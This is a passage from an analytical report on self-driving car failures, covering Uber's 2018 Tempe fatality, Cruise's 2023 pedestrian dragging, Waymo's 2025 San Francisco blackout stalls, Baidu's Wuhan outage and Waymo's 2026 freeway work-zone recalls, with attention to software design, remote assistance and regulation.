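| Full braking after the one-second wait | 36 mph |
| Uber's limits, with no wait | 31 mph |
| Uber's maximum, built up four times as fast, with no wait | 22 mph |
| Full braking, with no wait | Stops short |

The wait did great harm in combination with the other braking rules, but removing it alone would not have prevented the collision. Herzberg might still have survived if the car had reached her slightly later. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police estimate that she was 2.1 feet from getting clear of the car, a distance that takes about half a second to walk.

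The wrong predictions contributed more to the crash than the wait did. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the pedestrian and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's own limits. If the software had predicted then that she would cross, the situation would not have counted as an emergency, and the car could have braked without waiting.

### The factory brakes and the operator

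The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain supports the result. In that test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

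With the factory system off, emergency braking depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Video from the car is a poor check on this estimate, because investigators found that the road was much brighter to the eye than on the recording. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, which makes the estimate look generous. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. The test shows that a driver could have seen Herzberg, but not how soon a driver would have noticed her, because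 the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there.

Uber had used two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one operator. Cruise, a competitor, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The company knew phones were a problem because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. People are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails. Streetsblog reported that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how hard the operators' job was.

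The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures to keep them attentive, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Other contributing factors were Arizona's light oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

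Naming the operator first is open to question, because Uber's design relied on her alone to brake in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family, according to *What's my role?* (2024).

### A rare event or a foreseeable one

Some accounts treat the crash as a case of software meeting a situation it could not handle. The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018) presents it as an example of code that has become too complex to predict, and asks whether the crash was inevitable. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses it to argue for more testing on rare events and for software that detects unfamiliar situations and responds cautiously.

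Nobody could have predicted that exact sequence of labels, and the stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injury in ten years. Uber's cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times, but those laps were weak evidence of safety. At 11.2 miles each, they total about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, that distance without a death is compatible with a death rate nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

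The case that Uber should have foreseen the crash is stronger. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and Streetsblog reported that pedestrians had crossed there before. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

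Macrae cites press reports, based on company sources and internal documents, about why Uber did not act on what it knew. According to these reports, managers set a target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. A few days later, the company removed emergency braking from the software to reduce sudden stops. The reports also say that some serious near misses waited days for review. This evidence is less reliable than the data recorded by the car. Uber justified removing emergency braking as a safety measure that would avoid surprising other road users.

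The findings also suggest that much of the software's behavior was predictable. The switching labels were hard to predict, but the software was following rules engineers had chosen when it discarded the history, waited a second and did not brake for an unavoidable crash. Engineers could have planned for wrong labels without knowing which ones would occur. A detector for unfamiliar scenes might also have helped, but Uber already knew that people cross roads.

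### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later. Its software could now predict that a pedestrian might cross the road anywhere, and it kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed the one-second wait, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed the car to brake hard to make a crash less severe. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put two people in each car again, installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds, and created a safety department.

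Uber ran a new version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this scene, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other scenes.

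Uber also told the NTSB that removing the wait had not led to more false alarms. But the company was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, compared with 29 metres at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe. A slower car can brake later, when an object is much closer and the sensors have a better view of it, so the software is less likely to brake for something that isn't there.

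## San Francisco, October 2023: an automatic pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in central San Francisco, throwing her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Uber's car in Tempe had braked far too late, whereas Cruise's car did further harm through a fallback manoeuvre that its designers had added to make crash scenes safer.

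Most of the public evidence comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, and from the report's technical annex, written by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise filed both with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024) cautioned that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

### The first impact and the second

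The Nissan and the robotaxi waited side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. The woman then stepped onto the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's. The times below are from Exponent's reconstruction, and the first two speeds are from the graphs in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

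| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps onto the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and a swerve to the right |
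| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | | The car moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | | The left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | | A fault monitor orders a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that this apparently broke California's road rules, which require drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. A slower car would also have had more time to react when she ended up back in its lane.

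The software missed a second warning. It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the robotaxi's own, so it did not predict that the two might hit each other, or that a person in the next lane could end up in front of the robotaxi. Cruise staff later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane.

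Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. The braking command came half a second later and had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. On these figures, the software had 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact to start braking in time. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion, in the annex's summary, that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

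A human driver would have had the same 2.1 seconds. Exponent puts typical reaction times to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds, so only the quickest drivers would have stopped in time, and only if they saw the first impact. The robotaxi probably handled the initial collision no worse than most people would have from the same position and speed, but its behavior after it stopped is much harder to excuse.

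### How a frontal impact became a side impact

The software's tracking of the woman became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her, as she tumbled over its bonnet and roof. It last labelled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi's impact. It still detected something in the space ahead, and Cruise had programmed it to treat an unidentified obstacle as a possible person, so it braked hard. Uber's software in Tempe had no comparable precaution for objects it could not identify.

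After the impact, the car's collision detection system used the latest tracked positions of nearby objects to estimate where on the car the contact had occurred. By then the woman was so low and so close to the car that the lidar units supplying those positions could hardly detect her. Only her raised leg was visible to them, bent up and out towards the next lane. With so few consistent detections, the system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

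Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on who or what was involved in a collision, where the contact was and how severe it seemed. A frontal impact in this case would have led to an emergency stop, but the software took the collision for a side impact, which it treated as less serious, and chose to pull over in the outermost lane.

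The missing label did not affect this choice, because the system treated everything except vehicles as a person. Better handling of labels might have prevented the Tempe crash, but in San Francisco the software correctly treated what the car had hit as a person and had the wrong position for that person.

Even then, the car did not need to move, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the requirement for pulling over. But the edge of that lane was wrong on the car's map, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. Cruise called the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause. But according to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed where it was if the map had been correct, despite the mistake about the side impact.

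The car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, then reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on its left side the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Koopman suspects that the software's training data had no pictures of legs sticking out from under the car.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made the left front wheel spin. A mismatch then built up between the rotation of the left rear wheel and that of the other wheels. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car over the next three seconds. It had still not detected a person under the car, and without the mismatch the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

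### A safety rule depends on the situation it assumes

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or delay an ambulance. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. Cruise's designers had allowed for this by having the software keep the car stopped after some collisions. Their design was weak because the software made this choice using an estimate of where the pedestrian was, just when the sensors were least able to detect her.

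As an invented example, suppose that waiting in the lane for 30 seconds while a remote worker checks the cameras carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious second crash. Suppose also that driving off with someone underneath always causes a serious injury. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. The robotaxi had just hit something that its software presumed to be a person and had then failed to track, so its data could not justify that much confidence that the space under it was clear.

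A short wait would also have been practical. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman notes that remote assistance staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them remembered seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is known, including anyone who may be underneath.

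He suspects that Cruise had made its cars move so promptly because of public anger about robotaxis that blocked streets. The published reports neither confirm this nor rule it out. A rule that makes cars wait also assumes that the connection works and that someone is free to answer. Standing still may also be much more dangerous on a fast road than it was on this street, where the limit was 25 mph. No fixed response is safest after every collision, so safety depends heavily on whether the software can identify which kind of collision has happened.

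Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the map error, the car's systems worked largely as Cruise had designed them, but the design did not handle this situation.

### What a person at the wheel would have known

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This is persuasive, especially because Cruise was paying the firm. A driver would probably have seen the woman on the bonnet and then felt the wheel go over her. Even a driver who had missed the first collision would have had good reason to get out and look. The robotaxi's cameras and wheel sensors recorded much of the same evidence, but its software did not combine it to detect that someone was trapped.

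A person who understands a situation better does not necessarily behave better. The Nissan's driver had accelerated towards a woman standing in a crosswalk and hit her without braking. The Nissan stopped at about the time the robotaxi struck her, and then the Nissan's driver fled. The police considered that driver most at fault, but had not caught them when Koopman wrote about the crash in 2024. The robotaxi stayed at the scene, and remote staff could speak through it to the rescuers, who asked them to keep it still.

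### How rare the failure was

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided that the fleet's overall safety record did not justify a shutdown.

This was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But by the rule of three, five million miles without such an injury are consistent with a rate of up to 60 per 100 million miles. The record also could not be used to predict what the cars would do in the next crash of this kind, because their software still had the fault.

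Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often the fault could matter. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For 950 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, that would mean one every two and a half weeks to six months. Vogt had a point that a fleet with such a fault might still injure fewer people than human drivers do, but that would not justify leaving a known fault in place while engineers worked on a repair.

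### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said a car with the updated software would have remained stationary after the October collision. This is limited evidence, like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash. The recall also dealt only with the car's response after a collision, not with the failure to predict that the Nissan would hit the woman.

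California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) had already halted Cruise's driverless service in the state on 24 October, and the company paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later. The department's grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, it also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

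Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. In December 2024, GM (2024) said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and merge its engineers into GM's own work on driver assistance. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

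## San Francisco, December 2025: a robotaxi fleet in a power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis crossed intersections with dead signals more than 7,000 times that day, but many also stopped in intersections and traffic lanes and stayed there. Waymo's software usually recognised the dead signals correctly, unlike the Cruise software that misjudged where a person was in the crash two years earlier. The robotaxis got stuck because of a cautious rule that worked only when few cars needed it at once.

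Most of the detail comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January. The city's transport agency replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency departments. The city was arguing for new rules, which Waymo opposed.

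### From dark signals to a backlog

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes it also asks remote assistance staff to confirm that the car may go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to its post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout.

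A slow reply matters less for most other requests. Waymo was one of seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey about their remote assistance (Aurora, 2026), and it said that its cars often request advice even when they could confidently proceed. The cars resolve the vast majority of these requests themselves before anyone replies. But a car that had requested advice about a dark signal stood still until it got a reply.

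| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests begin to outrun the remote staff |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and later meets a stopped Waymo car |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a second fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
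| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

Waymo's filing describes no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. The car at the substation stopped more than two and a half hours before the backlog began, so the backlog can't have caused the stop, though the fire may have.

Accounts also differ on when the service stopped. Waymo's filing gives about 5:55 p.m. Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, quoted a company announcement from a little after 7 p.m. Common Dreams (2025) reported that the fleet was grounded at around 7 p.m., and a report on Newswav put it at 8 p.m. Waymo may have stopped taking passengers an hour before it told the press. Cars remained on the streets after Waymo suspended rides, because they still had to finish their trips and then park, or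 drive to a depot past more dark signals.

### What the 1,593 stops were

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, according to Waymo. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the Commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrongly reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though one car can stop several times. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the whole city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The 829 cars averaged 1.9 of these stops each, but Waymo has not disclosed how many cars made one, or how many were stopped at the same time.

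Some of the 1,593 stops had little to do with dark signals, because Waymo's total includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. The total leaves out waits shorter than two minutes. Even if all the counted stops happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings went ahead without a wait of two minutes or more.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Somebody retrieved the car in the remaining stops, of which there were at most 64. Waymo later told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and emergency workers made two. The 96% figure doesn't account for how long each stop lasted, so a car that blocked a junction for 50 minutes and then drove off counts as a success. At two minutes each, the stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the true total could be several times higher.

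On 9 January a Waymo representative refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The company released its totals three weeks later, but not the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,593 stops the power cut caused.

### What the city recorded

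City staff found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one car. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks these figures are far too low, because its staff were busy keeping services running and did not write everything down. It also admits that it can't cleanly separate the harm done by the robotaxis from that done by the power cut.

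According to the emergency services, a stopped Waymo car delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers warned robotaxi companies to avoid the area of the second fire as soon as firefighters set out, but a Waymo car still blocked a street that one unit needed. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 p.m. to have it moved and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency workers. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Meanwhile, they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly. On 8 June 2025, five calls to the hotline had taken 38 minutes, and Waymo had dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Whatever Waymo knew about mass signal failures, it had had six months'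 warning that its hotline could fail when dispatchers needed it.

Waymo and the city also disagree about how often emergency workers had to move the cars themselves. Waymo knows of two cases, but the city found at least four.

### How a short question becomes a long wait

Waymo's figure of about 70 on-duty remote staff dates from two months after the blackout. The company has not disclosed how many were working that day, how many of them could answer this kind of question, or how many requests arrived. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

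Suppose 800 cars send 45 requests a minute and the staff can answer 50, so cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises requests by a third, to 60 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute. After 55 minutes, the time between the start of Waymo's backlog and its suspension of rides, 550 requests are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait 550/50 = 11 minutes.

This calculation exaggerates the queue, because a car that is already waiting asks nothing new. With 550 cars waiting, only 250 would still be driving, and they would send about 19 requests a minute, far fewer than the staff could answer. The queue stops growing when the cars still driving send exactly 50 requests a minute. If *w* cars are waiting, that happens when:

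60 × (800 − *w*)/800 = 50, so *w* ≈ 133

The wait is then 133/50, or about 2.7 minutes. The same method gives the result for larger surges.

| Requests per minute with all 800 cars driving | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Almost none | Seconds |
| 60 | 133 | 2.7 minutes |
| 80 | 300 | 6 minutes |
| 120 | 467 | 9.3 minutes |

If the staff keep answering 50 requests a minute, the wait cannot exceed 16 minutes, however large the surge, because that is how long they need to answer all 800 cars once. But jammed streets could make each case take longer. If the staff manage only 30 requests a minute, a surge to 60 a minute leaves 400 cars waiting for 13 minutes each.

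The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He had noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Even after staff answer its request, a car at the back of such a line can't move until the car at the front does, and staff who handle each car separately may not know which one to help first.

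He also considered that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, or that their software might have rejected the advice it received. Axios also reported early on that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks. In its filing, Waymo blames only the backlog. A high share of the cars eventually drove on by themselves, which fits a backlog better than a general loss of connection but doesn't rule out local gaps in coverage.

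### One trigger for 800 cars

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes many units fail at once. Failures with separate causes rarely coincide in such large numbers. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the other cars, such as a badly parked lorry. On average, eight cars need help at any moment. More than 20 need it at less than one moment in 10,000, so enough staff for 20 cars would nearly always suffice. The probability that all 800 need help at once is 0.01⁸⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

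Now suppose that power cuts take up one-thousandth of the time, and that every car needs help during one. The average number of cars needing help rises only from 8 to 8.8, so a company that looked only at averages would hardly see a difference in its records. But the probability that all 800 cars need help at once is now one in a thousand.

Waymo's letter to Markey said that it sets staffing levels using expected mileage and the number of requests by city and time of day. Such forecasts can handle a busy Saturday, but not a surge that is missing from the past data. Its four remote assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, protect it if one centre fails, but much less if cars across a whole city need help with the same problem at once.

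The power cut also weakened several safeguards at once, each of which might have coped with one or two stranded cars. It shut down some of Waymo's facilities, clogged the roads its retrieval crews had to use and increased calls to its hotline.

Human drivers faced the same dark traffic signals, and many drove slowly or erratically. The blackout would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis. But each human driver decides alone when to cross, so a nervous one holds up only the traffic behind. Human drivers could also improvise. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars had crowded the intersection outside his home, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. A Common Dreams reporter did see a few robotaxis back out of intersections and park, though.

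### A failure of operations or of design

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The queue example supports his point about timing. Parked cars send no requests, so parking 133 of the 800 cars at the start would have kept requests to the 50 a minute that staff could answer. After a ten-minute delay, about 70 cars would already be stuck in the queue, and staff would have to free them before they could park.

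His division between software and operations is less convincing. Waymo's engineers chose to make a car wait in the road until a remote worker answered, and that choice is part of the driving system. Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, requires them to stay safe even if a remote worker never replies, for example by pulling off the motorway. A robotaxi in the middle of a jammed junction may have nowhere to pull over, but it could at least contact a remote worker before it enters.

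Waymo changed both its operations and its software. By the end of January, it had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that managers could react sooner, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region have more information about why the signals are dark and send fewer confirmation requests. In March, Waymo told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. SFCTA adds that the company had given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency.

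The regional flag is probably the most useful of these changes, because it reduces the number of questions cars send. In the example, the queue disappears if they send one-sixth fewer. Employing enough people to answer every car in a blackout would mean paying hundreds to sit idle on nearly all other days.

But the flag removes some human checks. If remote staff had been catching mistakes at dark signals, some will now go uncaught, and Waymo has not disclosed how often staff caught any. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings ended in a crash, the rule of three would still allow a crash rate as high as one in about 2,300 crossings, and staff had confirmed some of those 7,000. The flag is also a new common cause of failure, because setting it in the wrong place or too late affects every car in the region it covers.

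### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, three months after the San Francisco blackout, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan without any power cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw a message that help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). Police reported no injuries.

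Baidu had still not commented on the cause when Bloomberg reported on the case later in April (*China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Straits Times). A column on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud computers, which triggered a fallback manoeuvre to stop where they were. This explanation is not an official finding. The column also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

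If the column is right, the cars all stopped, some of them on fast roads, because they lost the connection meant to help cars in difficulty. Spare remote workers would have made no difference, because the cars could not reach them.

Chinese regulators reacted faster than Californian ones. They stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, when Baidu's service in Wuhan was already at a standstill. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that permits resumed in July. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to respond sensibly by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails.

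### The dispute over emergency plans

Waymo argues that the blackout does not call for new rules in California. In its filing, the company says that its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly, that it has already made improvements, and that a team of incident managers is on duty day and night. San Francisco wants the state to require an emergency plan from every robotaxi company, with stricter demands on larger fleets. Companies would have to consult local emergency services, test the plans in joint exercises, and share data on where their cars stop and for how long.

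The city's main worry is a larger disaster with many more robotaxis on the road. After an earthquake, stopped cars could block fire engines and evacuation routes while phone networks are down. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Smith's broader proposals include planning for lost communications and overwhelmed retrieval crews.

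Requiring emergency plans would achieve little by itself, since Waymo already had them in December. Joint exercises would be more useful. Simulating help requests from a few hundred cars at once could have exposed both the backlog and the busy hotline. The city also has a good case for access to the data, because it can't plan ambulance routes around stopped cars without knowing where they tend to stop.

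At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but could not say how many staff it had added for surges. It also would not commit to feeding the city's warnings about emergency scenes directly into its software, according to KQED. A state law already due to take effect on 1 July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds. Regulators can easily check the response time, but an operator who answers in time may still be unable to move the car.

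Three days after that deadline, Waymo cars got stuck again in San Francisco, around the Fourth of July fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports more than 30 stuck in a parking area, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports around a dozen in the traffic jam. Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out. The causes were crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures, so a flag for blackouts would not have helped. This weakens Waymo's argument that it can be left to fix each problem after it happens.

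Later that month the mayor, Daniel Lurie, who generally supports robotaxis, asked the state to set standards for extraordinary conditions as well as ordinary ones. He wants companies to prove that their cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic before deploying them at major events. Lurie has little power to require this because the state regulates robotaxis.

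## California freeways, 2026: robotaxis in closed lanes before and after a repair

Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026. Eleven of those incidents happened after the company had updated the software in every affected car to prevent them. The freeway incidents are a better test than the San Francisco blackout of whether a repair lasts, because Waymo had to describe both the fault and the remedy to NHTSA.

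An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must issue a recall, even if no car goes back to a workshop. It files a report that sets out the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. Waymo owns all its robotaxis and updates them remotely, so its recalls often describe changes it has already made.

### From Phoenix to the ban

Waymo began freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The spring and June dates below come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Most of the November dates come from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

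| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones, six times in all |
| 20 April | Waymo starts to review these events and restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 driving systems |
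| 16 to 29 June | All the driverless cars receive new software |
| 29 July | The press reports the return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280, and Waymo updates its software |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
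| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

According to Waymo's report, the return to freeways began on 25 June, a month before Holt (2026) announced it in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Trips before the announcement may not have been open to the public.

On 6 November the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break in San Francisco to clear debris, using patrol cars to hold back all the vehicles behind them and keep the road ahead empty. A Waymo car sped past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car also drove briefly on the shoulder.

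The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its order has no end date and covers both testing and passenger service, but the cars can still use ordinary streets. In 2023 the department halted Cruise's entire driverless service. Rules it adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operation without halting all of it, which makes it easier to act before anyone is hurt.

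Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities. Each of the two November recalls appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, the company's only remedy for cars driving in closed lanes was still to keep them off freeways.

### How a sensible rule can send a car through cones

Waymo explained in its June report that the cars could enter a work zone and drive through it at speed because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the work zone, or both. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. Waymo lists both causes for the seven Bay Area cars but does not say how many cars each one affected.

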